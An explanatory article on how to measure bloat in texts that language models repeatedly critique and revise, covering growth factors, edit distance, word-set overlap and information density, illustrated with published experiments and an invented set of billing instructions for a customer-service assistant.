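# Measuring bloat in text that a language model repeatedly criticises and revises

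## What counts as bloat when a text is revised again and again?

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a draft. A critic, often the same model, lists the draft's faults, and the model rewrites the draft to fix them. These two steps then repeat. People use such loops on prose for human readers, such as reports and letters, and on instructions for other models, such as the text that tells a customer-service assistant how to behave.

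Repeated revision can improve a text, but it can also make it longer, more repetitive, more hedged and less consistent without serving its reader any better. Bloat is growth of a text without a matching gain in usefulness, which is how well the text does its job. A word count measures growth but not usefulness, so it can't show bloat by itself. The evidence for usefulness has to come from outside the text, such as whether readers of a report can answer questions about its subject, or whether an assistant that follows a set of instructions treats customers correctly.

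### How the loop runs

Call the starting text draft 0. Each round of criticism and revision produces the next draft, so round 1 turns draft 0 into draft 1. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop. Earlier work on refinement had typically trained a separate model to make the revisions. Self-Refine used one existing model, with no further training, to write, criticise and revise the text, with a different prompt for each role.

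1. Draft. The model receives the task and writes draft 0.
2. Critique. The same model receives the task and the current draft and writes feedback. The prompt steers it towards feedback that is specific, meaning that it points to particular phrases, and actionable, meaning that it proposes a change likely to help.
3. Stop or go on. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score. The experiments allowed four rounds at most.
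4. Rewrite. The model receives the task together with all earlier drafts and all earlier feedback, and writes the next draft.

The basic loop of criticism and revision doesn't compare the new draft with the old one. It returns the latest draft, even if the last rewrite added fifty words and helped nobody. Madaan and colleagues noticed part of this problem on tasks where quality has several aspects, such as inventing acronyms. A round could improve one aspect and worsen another, so for these tasks they had the model score each aspect separately and used the scores to choose an output.

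A critic told to find faults may keep finding them, and so keep the text growing, but this depends on the task. On mathematics problems, ChatGPT acting as its own critic replied that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and its score rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

Where the loop did help, most of the help tended to come early. Madaan and colleagues reported these scores, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4:

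| Task | Draft 0 | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs run faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a passage | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The sentence-writing task gained 11.3 points in its first round, 6.4 in its second and 3.0 in its third. Sentiment reversal did not follow this pattern and gained most in its second round. These results come from 2023 models, and the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones. Shrinking gains still matter for bloat, because if a text lengthens at a steady rate while the gains shrink, each added word improves the text less than the one before. How fast real drafts lengthen has to be measured separately.

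### Where the word comes from

This sense of "bloat" comes from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. A run starts with small random programs, gives each a fitness score for its performance on a task, and builds the next generation by altering and recombining the ones that score well. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that average program size would stay fairly stable for some generations, then climb steeply without a matching rise in fitness.

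*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), a survey of the field's theory, quotes the usual definition of bloat, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". The word "significant" allows for some return but doesn't specify how much would be enough. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) likewise counts growth as bloat when fitness changes slightly or not at all. Whether a 2% improvement justifies doubling a text's length depends on how much the extra length burdens the reader, and no definition can settle that in advance.

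Programs grow this way even when the edits don't favour growth. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* describes runs in which random edits added instructions half the time and removed them half the time, and average size still rose. According to Trujillo, Muñoz and colleagues (2016), in *neat Genetic Programming*, the best-established explanation is that there are exponentially more long programs than short ones for any given level of fitness, so a search for fitness drifts towards long programs.

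Much of the surplus does nothing. One example from the 2018 survey is code inside an "if" statement whose condition is never true. The computer never runs that code, so changing it doesn't affect fitness, and an algorithm that accepts any new program no worse than its parent will accept those changes.

A sentence that makes no difference to anything the reader does is comparable to code that never runs, and there are surely more long texts than short ones at any level of usefulness. The comparison is limited, though, because genetic programming makes random edits and selects among hundreds of programs by measured fitness, while a critique-and-revise loop usually has one draft, deliberate edits and a critic's opinion. Dead code also does less harm, since a computer skips it, whereas a reader has to read a useless sentence to find out that it is useless, and a model may try to act on it. Genetic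 programming provides a good definition of bloat for texts, but it does not prove that texts bloat for the same reasons.

### Putting the definition into a number

The definition translates directly into a ratio. Write L for length and U for usefulness, with a subscript for the draft:

bloat ratio = [(L<sub>t</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>) / L<sub>0</sub>] ÷ [(U<sub>t</sub> − U<sub>0</sub>) / U<sub>0</sub>]

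The ratio is the relative growth in length divided by the relative gain in usefulness. A text that grows by 20% and becomes 20% more useful has a ratio of 1. A higher ratio means that the text grew more for each unit of improvement.

The trouble starts when the improvement is small, which is exactly the case that bloat is about. Suppose that a set of instructions grows from 100 words to 150, so that relative growth is 0.5, and that an assistant following the original version handled 80 of 100 test questions correctly. The ratio then depends on the new count like this:

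| Correct replies after revision | Relative gain | Bloat ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 82 | 0.025 | 20 |
| 81 | 0.0125 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | undefined |
| 79 | −0.0125 | −40 |

The text is the same in both rows, but a difference of two correct replies out of a hundred changes the ratio from 40 to −40. Chance alone produces larger differences than that. If the true success rate is 80% and the questions are independent, the number of correct replies has a standard deviation of 4.

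The ratio of percentage change in length to percentage change in correct replies can also be the same for a good revision and a bad one. Suppose a 100-word text gets 80 correct replies out of 100. If a revision lengthens it to 150 words and correct replies fall to 72, the ratio is −5. The ratio is also −5 if the revision shortens it to 50 words and correct replies rise to 88. The ratio also depends on whether improvement is measured in correct replies or in errors. If the text grows to 150 words and correct replies rise from 80 to 81, the gain is 1.25% and the ratio is 40. Measured as a fall in errors from 20 to 19, the same improvement is 5% and the ratio is 10.

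The round-by-round ratio of length growth to improvement is least reliable in later rounds, where the gains are smallest. In the program-speeding task above, each round improved on the previous draft by about 23%, then 3.3%, then 3.2%. If the output had grown by 10% every round, the ratio would have gone from 0.4 to 3.0 to 3.1, and a small error in any of the late scores would have changed it a lot.

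It is safer to keep length and usefulness separate than to combine them in a ratio. *Reassembling Operator Equalisation* (Silva, 2011) compared methods of controlling bloat by plotting fitness against program length, without showing time. The same plot works for drafts, with length on the horizontal axis and usefulness on the vertical. A revision that moves a draft to the right is bloat if usefulness does not rise, and useful growth if it does. A draft whose usefulness has not changed can still be plotted, whereas the ratio would be undefined.

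Another way to avoid the ratio is to penalise length. *Influence of Bloat Control on Relocation Rules Automatically Designed via Genetic Programming* describes the common version, in which the search adds to each program's score a penalty equal to the program's size times a fixed coefficient. The arithmetic is stable, but somebody has to choose the coefficient, and for a text that means deciding how many extra words one more correct reply justifies. The 2018 survey mentions a rule that needs no coefficient, which is to prefer the smaller of two programs with equal fitness.

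None of this helps if the usefulness score comes from the same critic that guides the revisions. In genetic programming, a program can do well on the cases used to evolve it and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, started from evidence that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting, or the reverse, and proposed separate measures for the two. Similarly, a critic may keep approving revisions that make a text no more useful to its reader, even if the text doesn't get longer.

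### Growth that a text needed

Some texts grow because they were incomplete. In an example from *Self-Refine*, a chatbot replies to a user who wants to play table tennis. Draft 0 is a remark that the game is a great way to socialise and stay active. The critique is that the reply contains nothing about the game or how to play it, and the rewrite is longer because the chatbot describes the sport and asks whether the user has played before. In the sentence-writing task from the table, a draft that leaves out ten of its thirty concepts can hardly improve without new words. In another example, revision shortens a program by replacing its loop, which adds up the numbers from 1 to N, with a one-line formula that also runs faster.

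A text may even have to grow before it improves. Trujillo and colleagues describe NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks that starts from the smallest possible network and adds parts. A new part has a random setting and may lower fitness at first, so NEAT protects new structures from immediate competition. Similarly, a section added to a report in one round may be of little use until the model connects it to the rest in the next. If the report were judged strictly after every round, such a section would be cut.

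Three terms help describe what a round of revision did to a text before judging whether it did any good. Accretion adds material and keeps what was already there. Compression shortens the text but keeps the content. Churn replaces wording with little change in content or length, as when "If the record does not show the answer" becomes "If the answer is missing from the record" and then changes back a round later.

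Any of these can help or harm. Accretion repaired the table-tennis reply. Compression can drop a condition that the reader needed. Churn barely changes the word count, but it uses up rounds, and each rewording can accidentally change the meaning. A single round may also do several of these at once. If it cuts eighty words from one paragraph and adds eighty to another, the total word count stays the same.

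### A small example

The following invented instructions are for an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. They are short enough for a reader to check every count by hand.

Draft 0 has 24 words:

> Answer billing questions from the account record. If the record does not show the answer, say so and pass the customer to a person.

Draft 1 keeps all of that and adds 14 words, for a total of 38:

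> Be careful to be accurate. Note that records may sometimes be out of date.

Draft 2 keeps all of draft 1 and adds 21 words, for a total of 59:

> Always give the customer an answer before ending the chat. Where appropriate, rely on the account record when answering billing questions.

Every round here adds text without removing or altering a word. It is easy to imagine a sensible-sounding critique behind each addition: the instructions do not stress accuracy, they ignore stale records, a customer might leave with nothing, and the use of the record deserves more emphasis. Yet each of the four new sentences has a different fault.

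"Be careful to be accurate" is a vague exhortation. Draft 0 already included instructions on where the assistant should find the answer and what to do if it was not there, and the new sentence adds no step to either. Vague criticism tends to produce revisions like this one, and the ablation tests in *Self-Refine* suggest that it also leads to worse results. On sentiment reversal with ChatGPT, specific feedback scored 43.2 and generic feedback 31.2. The gap was much smaller on program speed, at 27.5 against 26.0.

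The caveat "Note that records may sometimes be out of date" is true, and it may matter to a customer with a recent payment, but it doesn't specify what the assistant should do. The assistant might warn the customer, look for a date on the record, hand the case over, or start to doubt records that are correct.

The sentence "Always give the customer an answer before ending the chat" conflicts with an earlier rule. Under draft 0, when the record does not show the answer, the assistant should admit that it doesn't know and hand the chat to a colleague. The new sentence requires an answer first. A generous reader could count "I don't know, but a colleague will help" as an answer, but an assistant that takes "always" literally may make something up. This addition could do the most damage of the four, though it is not the longest. It has ten words, and the sentence after it has eleven.

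The last sentence, "Where appropriate, rely on the account record when answering billing questions", is a hedged restatement of draft 0's opening instruction. It is longer and weakens the instruction, because the assistant now has one sentence that requires it to use the record and another that lets it decide when to do so.

Draft 0 gave no guidance on stale records. A better round 1 might have added only this: "If the customer says that the record is out of date, pass the customer to a person." That is 17 words, three more than the actual round 1 added, and it brings the draft to 41 words. It is the worse revision by word count, even though it tells the assistant what to do when a record is stale.

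## How much do texts grow from round to round, and how is that measured?

The billing instructions grew from 24 words to 38 and then to 59. The growth factor is the length of a draft divided by the length of draft 0, so for the 59-word draft it is 59 / 24, or 2.46. Researchers also measure length in characters, lines of code, and tokens, which are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The same revision can have different growth factors in different units, so a growth factor is hard to interpret without its unit.

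Loops also differ in how many rounds they run. To compare them, the growth factor can be converted into a mean growth per round, where T is the number of rounds:

mean growth per round = (L<sub>T</sub> / L<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1/T</sup> − 1

For the sample, average growth per round is the square root of 2.46, minus 1, or about 57%. The first round lengthened the text by 58% and the second by 55%.

The formula is for compound growth, in which a text grows by the same percentage each round. At 57% a round, draft 10 would have about 2,150 words. The sample gained 14 words in the first round and 21 in the second. If it kept gaining the average of 17.5 words a round, draft 10 would have only 199. Two rounds are too few to show which projection is closer, and real drafts may follow neither, so reporting the length of every draft is safer.

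### Measuring the edits as well as the length

A round can cut some passages and add others, so a text's length may change little even when much of it has been edited. Counting inserted and deleted words separately shows how much editing took place. The sample has no deletions, so its revisions only added text.

Edit distance combines both kinds of change in one figure. It is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one draft into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer draft gives the normalised edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical drafts to 1 for a complete rewrite.

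The overlap of word sets is the number of distinct words that two drafts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. It ignores word order and repetition. Draft 0 contains 19 distinct words. Draft 1 contains the same 19 and 11 new ones, so the overlap is 19 / 30, or 0.63.

For the sample, counting in words throughout, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | Draft 0 to 1 | Draft 1 to 2 | Draft 0 to 2 |
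|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 24 to 38 | 38 to 59 | 24 to 59 |
| Words inserted | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Words deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised edit distance | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of word sets | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The second round added the rule that conflicts with draft 0 and the hedged restatement of draft 0's opening instruction, yet the overlap rose from 0.63 to 0.71, as it would if the text were settling down. Each of these sentences adds six new words, so they affect the overlap equally, even though one contradicts the draft and the other repeats it. The overlap also ignores word order, so "Pass the customer to a person" and "Pass the person to a customer" have an overlap of 1.

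Edit distance registers word order, but it gives every word the same weight. Suppose a round changes "If the record does not show the answer" to "If the answer is missing from the record". Both clauses have eight words and mean the same thing, but the change takes five word substitutions, for a distance of 5 / 24, or 0.21, across the whole of draft 0. Deleting only the word "not" gives a distance of 1 / 24, or 0.04, a fifth as much, even though the assistant would then hand over exactly those customers whose answers are on the record.

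Comparing only neighbouring drafts, or only the first and last, can also mislead. If the next round restores the original clause, each of the two rounds has a distance of 0.21, but the distance from the first draft to the last is 0. Comparing the sum of all rounds' distances with the distance from draft 0 to the final draft shows how much of the editing was churn.

Some researchers measure change in meaning instead. An embedding model turns each draft into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Rewording that keeps the meaning should produce a small distance. The distance doesn't show whether a change in meaning improved the text.

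### Eleven rounds of "improve it"

Texts can grow by far more than a factor of 2.46. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran a loop on 50 tasks in each of three domains: proposing a research idea about a given keyword, writing a short data analysis program, and solving a hard mathematics problem. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each run had 12 turns, with draft 0 followed by eleven rounds of revision.

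The loop had no critic. A fixed one-line instruction took the place of the critique, and it was the same in every round of a run. Three of the instructions were vague: improve it, make it better, or refine it. The others asked for something specific:

- for ideas, more novelty or more practicality
- for code, more speed or more readability
- for mathematics, more detail on each step or a different method

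Javaji and colleagues give two wordings of the vague instructions, neither of which identifies a fault to fix. The version in the main text opens by telling the model that its work "can be better", while the version in the appendix, which lists the exact prompts, opens by telling it that the work "is good".

#### Code that grew as it stopped working

For code, the growth factor counts lines. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tasks:

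| Instruction | Draft 1 | Draft 3 | Draft 5 | Draft 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine it | 1.6 | 10.7 | 34.9 | 44.2 |
| Make it better | 2.5 | 26.1 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Improve it | 2.2 | 14.8 | 32.1 | 24.0 |
| Maximise speed | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Maximise readability | 1.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

With the prompt "make it better", the code grew by a mean of 41% per round, but no single round was close to that figure. The second round nearly quadrupled the code, the fifth added 8%, and the last draft was shorter than draft 5. Reporting only the mean would hide both the rapid early growth and the later plateau.

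These are also averages of ratios, which give great weight to programs that started short, so a typical program may have grown less than the 44-fold average. If one program grows from 2 lines to 200 and another from 50 to 75, the average growth factor is about 51, although the total amount of code grew only 5.3-fold.

As the code grew, it worked less often. Javaji and colleagues ran each draft against the unit tests for its task, small programs that check whether code gives the right results. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B did best on draft 0, where up to 90% of Claude's programs passed. Their pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by draft 3. GPT-OSS-20B's code grew up to 34-fold under the vague instructions.

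Code from the other two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama, never grew more than about five-fold on average, but its pass rates also fell early and didn't recover, so the growth factor doesn't measure the damage to the code.

Code can also get worse while still passing its tests. Llama's program for one charting task passed in 10 of its 12 drafts. Over the same drafts, a Gemini model's readability score for the program fell from 8 to 2 out of 10, and its score for whether the solution suited the size of the problem fell from 7 to 1.

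#### Longer solutions with better answers

In mathematics, long drafts were associated with better results. When the instruction was to elaborate on each step, GPT-OSS-20B's solutions grew 37.9-fold in words, and 74% of its final answers were correct. Claude's solutions grew 6.2-fold, with 76% correct, and Llama's grew 4.0-fold, with 82% correct. Averaged over all five instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%.

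The instruction made a large difference to both length and accuracy. For Llama, the last drafts compare as follows:

| Instruction | Growth factor | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | 4.0 | about 82% |
| Make it better | 2.3 | about 44% |
| Improve it | 2.0 | about 34% |
| Refine it | 1.9 | at most 16% |
| Give a different method | 1.3 | at most 22% |

The instruction to elaborate made solutions longer but also asked for detail, and working through the steps may have exposed errors, so the correct answers can't be attributed to length itself. GPT-OSS-20B's solutions grew nine times as much as Llama's under the same instruction and were correct less often.

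The size of Llama's improvement also calls for caution. Llama was the smallest of the models whose size is public, started at 6.9%, and finished ahead of Claude on difficult problems. A Gemini model was given all twelve solutions and the correct answer, and judged whether each final answer was equivalent to the correct one. Until someone repeats the result with an independent check, it is easier to believe that Llama improved than that it improved by this much.

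Late rounds could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On one problem about numbers that add up to perfect squares, Claude was asked to improve its solution and had the right answer in drafts 2 to 5, but then went back to a wrong answer and defended it through draft 11. Claude's mathematics solutions grew only 1.7-fold on average under that instruction, so a length limit would probably not have caught the mistake.

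#### Ideas that grew in different ways

For research ideas, Javaji and colleagues also measured lexical novelty, the share of two- and three-word phrases in a draft that no earlier draft contained. When the models were told to be more novel and surprising, Llama's ideas grew more than 16-fold, but their lexical novelty ended at 0.084. Claude's grew 4.2-fold and ended at 0.843. GPT-OSS-20B ended at 0.812 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 0.618.

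Llama's drafts therefore grew long mostly by adding to and repeating what was already there. The embedding distance between its consecutive drafts fell from 0.155 in round 1 to 0.028 in round 11. Claude's fell only from 0.242 to 0.207, because it kept replacing its ideas.

New phrases did not make the ideas better. One of Claude's runs began with a proposal to map ocean currents using swarms of small sensors. Draft 2 proposed quantum-entangled organisms that could sense the past and future, and draft 11 described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini judge raised its originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered its feasibility score from 5 to 1. The growth factor would have shown less bloat in this run than in Llama's repetitive drafts, although neither would have been useful to a scientist.

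### A loop that forgot the task

After draft 0, the models in this experiment received only their own previous output and the one-line instruction, not the original task. Javaji and colleagues chose this "memoryless" design as a stress test of whether a model could improve its work without reminders. In *Self-Refine*, by contrast, the model saw the task in every round.

The design matters most for the ideas. The initial prompt required each idea to be original, feasible and clear, and to fit into 100 to 200 words, including any background, but none of these requirements appeared in later rounds. An idea that began within the limit would reach 420 to 840 words if it grew 4.2-fold, and 1,600 to 3,200 if it grew 16-fold. A person who had not seen the limit might easily have exceeded it too.

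The same goes for the ocean idea. The only instruction Claude could see was to add more novelty and surprise, and it complied. That is a failure of the loop, but it isn't good evidence that a model that could see the full task while revising would drift in the same way.

For code, the missing task may explain part of the collapse in test results. Unit tests usually expect particular names and a particular form of output. A model that is no longer shown the problem may rename something or wrap a three-line answer in a general-purpose tool, which makes the tests fail. In the charting example, one of the two failed drafts had an error because it referred to a function that didn't exist. It is unclear how many of the other failures came from broken logic and how many from code that no longer fitted its tests.

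The mathematics results show that a model can sometimes keep working after it loses the task. A solution often contains enough of the problem for the model to continue, whereas a short piece of code may contain very little. Javaji and colleagues did not run the same loop with the task in view, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the missing task.

### Abstracts that stopped changing

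In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that drafts settled almost at once. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning for ten rounds at the model's default temperature and another ten at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and 0 is the least random setting.

At temperature 0, the mean normalised edit distance was 0.0592 in round 1 and 0.0003 in round 10. At the default temperature, a simple curve fitted the averages closely:

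edit distance ≈ 0.0585 × e<sup>−0.923t</sup> + 0.0070

Here t is 0 for round 1, 1 for round 2, and so on. The curve gives about 0.066 for round 1, 0.030 for round 2, 0.016 for round 3 and 0.011 for round 4. The decaying part shrinks by about 60% each round. The constant, 0.0070, is the small amount of editing that continues however long the loop runs. Wu and colleagues describe such edits as changes to punctuation, hyphens and minor phrasing.

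They then turned this into a stopping rule. A round counts as settled if it meets both of these conditions:

- the normalised edit distance is below 0.02
- the word count changes by less than 3%

The loop can stop after two settled rounds in a row. By this standard, all 50 abstracts settled at both temperatures, on average after 1.4 rounds at temperature 0 and 2.4 at the default. A smaller test on 15 abstracts from the 2020 conference, written before such models were in common use, gave similar results, averaging 1.7 rounds at temperature 0.

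The condition on word count adds little to the one on edit distance. If a round lengthens the text by 3% and changes nothing else, the edit distance is about 0.029, well over the limit. The word count would matter mainly when the added or deleted words were unusually short.

The rule also misses slow growth. A draft that grew by 1.9% every round would count as settled from the beginning, but after ten rounds it would be 21% longer. Deleting a "not" from a 200-word abstract would also pass, as long as the rest stayed almost the same. So the rule is good for saving effort once a model has no more edits to make, but meeting it doesn't show that the text is right or that it has stopped growing.

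Abstracts that came back unchanged in one round sometimes changed in a later one. At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged at least once in ten rounds, yet 8% changed in round 10. At the default temperature, 94% came back unchanged at least once, and 44% changed in round 10. Requiring two settled rounds is therefore sensible, though it doesn't guarantee that the text will stop changing.

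#### Why these drafts had little reason to grow

GPT-5.5 had instructions to improve conciseness, clarity, coherence and style without adding new information or removing important information. It was also meant to avoid needless paraphrase and leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be. Continuing to add material would have violated these instructions, which were repeated in every round along with the paper's title.

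The output also had a cap of 700 tokens, or roughly 500 English words. That is about twice the length of a typical conference abstract, so the cap would have prevented extreme growth but still let an abstract lengthen considerably. The prompt probably limited length more than the cap did. Wu and colleagues recorded word counts but give no average change in length, so their results show that editing slowed down but not whether the abstracts got longer or shorter.

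The evidence that the abstracts improved comes from one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It compared drafts 0, 1 and 10 of ten abstracts from the runs at temperature 0 and picked draft 10 every time. Its average conciseness scores were 3.9 out of 5 for draft 0, 4.2 for draft 1 and 5.0 for draft 10.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the edit distances. Most abstracts barely changed after the first round or two, yet the judge rated the improvement in conciseness as larger between drafts 1 and 10 than between drafts 0 and 1. A few small edits may have made the abstracts noticeably more concise, or the judge may give higher scores to text that a language model has polished repeatedly. Ten abstracts and a single model are too few to show which explanation is right, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would provide a stronger test.

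### Adding where an editor would cut

A model has more room to expand an ordinary document than an abstract, since there is nearly always another example or section to add. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to suggest improvements to 22 documents, including essays, business memos and instructional guides. They also collected suggestions from expert human editors for five of the documents.

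The most common verbs in the models' suggestions included "add", "include", "explain" and "create". The editors also often used "remove", "change", "rewrite" and "replace". For a guide to planning food for a backpacking trip, Gemini suggested a new section on the joys and challenges of cooking outdoors, while an editor suggested condensing two paragraphs under one heading.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Gooding and colleagues discarded model suggestions that resembled earlier ones and kept sampling until they had a varied set, while the editors had no such filter. A model that had already proposed its obvious cuts might have had to propose additions to produce something new. But the verbs still indicate a plausible cause of growth, since a critique made up mostly of requests for more material will tend to produce a longer draft.

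Gooding and colleagues then had each model carry out its own suggestions, five at a time, for ten rounds. After each round, the model made new suggestions for the revised document. Human raters compared the revised versions with the originals on a five-point scale and checked whether the model had carried out each suggestion correctly.

Claude carried out its suggestions most accurately and inserted far more text than the other two models, but raters preferred the documents those models revised. GPT-4o inserted little, and its ratings rose steadily over the rounds. Across the three models, ratings were lower when insertions were larger and higher when deletions were larger (p < 0.001 for both). The amount of inserted text had no significant relationship with whether the edits were correct (p = 0.748), so a model could carry out a suggestion exactly and still make the document worse.

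This is better evidence of bloat than a growth factor alone, because people judged the documents, but it doesn't prove that the extra words caused the lower ratings. The models that added more text may also have added less relevant material, and Gooding and colleagues blame additions that moved a document away from its purpose. The procedure also required every round to apply five suggestions chosen to be unlike the earlier ones, so a document that needed only six changes would still have received fifty.

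### How often people revise, and a case of shrinking

People usually stop revising much sooner, at least in their public drafts. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, collected 31,631 revisions of Wikipedia articles, news stories and research paper abstracts. About 81% were the first revision of a document, 16% were the second, and fewer than 1% were the fourth or fifth. On average, people made 1.61 revisions per document.

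Du and colleagues also trained two models, PEGASUS and FELIX, on these revisions and let each revise until it made no further changes, up to a maximum of ten rounds. PEGASUS stopped after 2.57 rounds on average, while FELIX continued to the maximum. FELIX's extra rounds reflect a failure to stop, not documents that needed more work.

The human average is a loose baseline because it counts versions that a writer saved or published, and a writer may go through many private drafts before that. Du and colleagues do not report how much the texts grew. In a hand-labelled sample, about 22% of the edits added or updated information, so even the human revisions were not just polishing.

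Repeated attempts can also get shorter. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, revealing the question piece by piece in some conversations. In those conversations, the first answer averaged 86 characters and the tenth 57. The same question, asked in a single turn, produced an answer of 18 characters.

Each turn could bring new information, so this wasn't a critique-and-revise loop, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The tenth answer has a growth factor of 0.66 measured against the first attempt and 3.2 measured against the single-turn answer. If draft 0 is already padded, a loop can cut it every round and still end with a text that is too long.

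Shorter answers were not consistently more accurate, either. Accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% on the tenth, though the later averages include only conversations that lasted that long.

### Which conditions go with growth?

The three experiments with repeated revision by current or recent general-purpose models differed in almost every respect:

| Study | Text | What the model had in view | Instruction | Length |
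|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javaji and colleagues | Ideas, code, mathematics | Its previous output | Fixed, often vague | From slight shrinkage to 44-fold growth |
| Wu and colleagues | Research abstracts | The title and the latest draft | Be concise and add no new information | Edits nearly stopped within a few rounds |
| Gooding and colleagues | Documents of many kinds | The latest draft | Carry out five new suggestions | Insertions varied widely between models |

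Because so much changed at once, comparing entries in the last column can't show which condition mattered. The best evidence comes from comparisons within one experiment that changed only one condition and kept the loop the same.

The instruction has the clearest effect on whether and how much a text grows. Claude's code grew 44-fold when Claude was told to refine it and 9.8-fold when told to make it readable. GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics solutions grew 2.8-fold when the model was told to elaborate, but shrank to 74% of their original length when it was told to find a different method.

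Growth also depends on the kind of text and the model. Under the same instruction to make its work better, Claude's code grew 43.7-fold and its mathematics solutions 3.3-fold. Code was measured in lines and solutions in words, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. Under the instruction to elaborate, GPT-OSS-20B's solutions grew 37.9-fold and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2.8-fold.

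The evidence for the visible task and the length cap is much weaker, because none of these experiments ran the same loop with and without the task, or with and without a cap. A model would probably respect a 200-word limit more often if it could see the limit, and a hard cap on output prevents unlimited growth. None of the experiments involved revising instructions for another model either, so they provide no measurement to compare with the 57% growth per round in the billing example.

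## How is information density measured, and is a denser text a better one?

The growth factor doesn't measure how much information the extra words in the billing instructions gave the assistant. Information density is the amount of distinct content per word or token, under a stated rule for counting content. Researchers mainly count content by splitting a text into separate statements, counting certain parts of speech, or using a language model to calculate how predictable each token is.

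### Distinct units per 100 words

A unit is the smallest statement or instruction that a reader can judge on its own. The measure is:

density = 100 × distinct units / words

Draft 0 of the billing instructions has three units: answer from the record, admit it when the record doesn't show the answer, and in that case pass the customer to a person. Draft 1 adds two, the instruction to be accurate and the warning about outdated records. Draft 2 adds one, the rule about always giving an answer. Its other new sentence repeats draft 0's opening instruction, so it isn't a distinct unit.

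Under a stricter rule, a unit counts only if it specifies what the assistant should do in an identifiable case, so the exhortation and the caveat don't count. The table also includes the better version of round 1 suggested earlier, which tells the assistant to hand over customers who report a stale record.

| Draft | Words | All distinct units | Per 100 words | Usable instructions only | Per 100 words |
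|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 | 24 | 3 | 12.5 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Draft 1 | 38 | 5 | 13.2 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Draft 2 | 59 | 6 | 10.2 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Better draft 1 | 41 | 4 | 9.8 | 4 | 9.8 |

If every distinct unit counts, draft 1 looks better than draft 0. Draft 0 uses eight words per unit, and draft 1 adds "Be careful to be accurate", which is one unit in five words. The new sentence raises the density but gives the assistant nothing to act on, and any short platitude would have the same effect. Counting this way also ranks the better revision last of the four.

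The better revision has more usable instructions per 100 words than drafts 1 and 2, but fewer than draft 0, because its new instruction takes 17 words. A useful addition lowers density whenever it takes more words per unit than the existing text. Density can also rise when a cut does harm. For example, deleting draft 0's second sentence would leave one unit in seven words, or 14.3 per 100, but the assistant would have no instruction for missing answers. The number of units should therefore always be reported with the density.

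The stricter rule also counts "Always give the customer an answer before ending the chat", since every chat ends, although this sentence conflicts with the rule on missing answers. So the stricter rule filters out empty sentences but counts good and bad instructions alike.

### How the splitting changes the count

These counts depend on where one unit stops and the next begins. Most methods for splitting texts into units come from fact-checking. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines a unit as an indivisible fact about a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals, and requires it to be verifiable and to make sense without its context. An instruction such as "Pass the customer to a person" is neither true nor false, so instructions need a different definition of a unit, such as one action under one condition.

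Even for facts, the boundaries between units are unclear. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one unit or three: that she won a medal, where, and when. In the billing instructions, "say so and pass the customer to a person" could count as a single action. Draft 0 would then have two units and a density of 8.3.

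When a language model splits a text into units, the count still depends on the splitting method. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran six methods on the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. The methods found between 20.0 and 42.3 units per biography on average, counting only units that the original sentence supported. Changing the splitter could therefore double the measured density of an unchanged text.

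Two of the methods used the same worked examples with different instructions, and both produced about 32 units. The method that produced 42.3 used new examples, which Wanner and colleagues had broken down by hand as far as they could. The examples in the prompt therefore seem to matter more than the wording of the instructions. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's "suspenseful and thrilling films", only the method with the new examples separated the two adjectives, and none of the six methods separated the day, month and year of his death.

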